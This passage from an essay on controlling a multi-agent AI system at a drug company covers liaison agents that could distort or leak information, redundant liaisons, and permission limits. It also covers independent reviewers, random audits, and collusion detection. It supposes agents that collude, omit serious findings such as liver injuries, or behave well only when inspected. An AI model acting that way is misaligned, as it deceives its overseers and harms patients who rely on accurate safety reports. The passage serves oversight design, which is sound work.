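A liaison is in direct contact with 12 other agents, only three more than an ordinary agent. But everything its nine colleagues tell the other 30 agents passes through it, so the liaison can distort all of it. Like Fuchs, it also has legitimate access to most of what it could misuse.

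The company could appoint a second liaison in each group and have both write summaries independently. If all eight liaisons can contact those in other groups, the number of pairs that can communicate rises from 186 to 204. If each liaison has a 1% chance of leaving out something important and their errors are independent, the chance that both leave it out is 1 in 10,000. But two copies of one model might miss the same thing for the same reason, and the chance that both leave it out could then be close to 1%. The second liaison should therefore be a different model, though this adds testing and maintenance work.

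A second liaison makes leaks more likely. If each has a 1% chance of passing on something it should not, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. The company has to decide whether a missing fact or a leak would be worse. For a drug-safety report, it is probably the missing fact.

The company can also limit a liaison's powers. The six agencies recommend temporary credentials for powerful actions and a ban on agents changing their own permissions. The company could replace each liaison with a fresh copy after every task, so that no liaison could build up knowledge of all four groups. But a fresh copy would take longer to recognize that something in today's laboratory results explained a puzzle from last week.

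All this assumes that the company controls every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from a case where several organizations put their agents into a shared system under agreed rules, and none can impose its own controls on the whole system. If a contractor ran the laboratory group, the company might have to accept the contractor's word that its liaison was safe, as the Army accepted Britain's word about Fuchs. The company could insist on doing its own tests of the liaison, but a contractor with a valuable model might refuse or charge more.

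### People who can read every group's work

Someone has to be able to compare the four groups. Errors can last when only one person reviews the work, as in the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. The drug company would therefore need several reviewers who can open any group's files and don't answer to the manager responsible for delivering the report. Idowu and colleagues similarly recommend that the team that tunes agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion.

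Dividing the agents makes the reviewers' job easier. Suppose each pair in contact exchanges 20 messages a day and a person needs half a minute to read one:

| What the reviewers read | Messages a day | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with all 40 agents connected | 15,600 | 130 hours |
| Everything, with four groups and four liaisons | 3,720 | 31 hours |
| Only messages between liaisons | 120 | 1 hour |

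The reduction would be smaller in practice, because liaisons would have to pass on much of what the agents used to tell one another directly. Still, one person could probably read everything that passed between groups, a complete view that Groves's censors never had.

A reviewer who read only the liaisons' messages would miss a plan that formed inside one group. The reviewer could also read a random 5% of the messages within groups, which would take another hour and a half a day. If a plan took 30 messages, the reviewer would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of reading at least one of them, but would still have to recognize it as part of a plan. Random audits also keep agents from learning to behave well only when they expect an inspection, which is why Idowu and colleagues favor including some.

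These reviewers have access to everything, so each additional one increases the risk of a leak. The combined log creates a similar risk. The six agencies warn that systems of agents attract attackers because they gather so much sensitive information in one place. The log would contain most of that information for the company's agents.

Division also makes mistakes harder to trace. In another of the agencies' scenarios, several agents with narrow jobs contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can easily tell which one caused it. The log helps, but the agencies note that logs are often very large and repetitive.

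The messages may also look normal. A reviewer who read only the side-effect liaison's summary would see an account of minor complaints, with no sign that a dozen liver injuries were missing. To find the injuries, the reviewer would have to check the draft's statement that there were no serious findings against the original reports.
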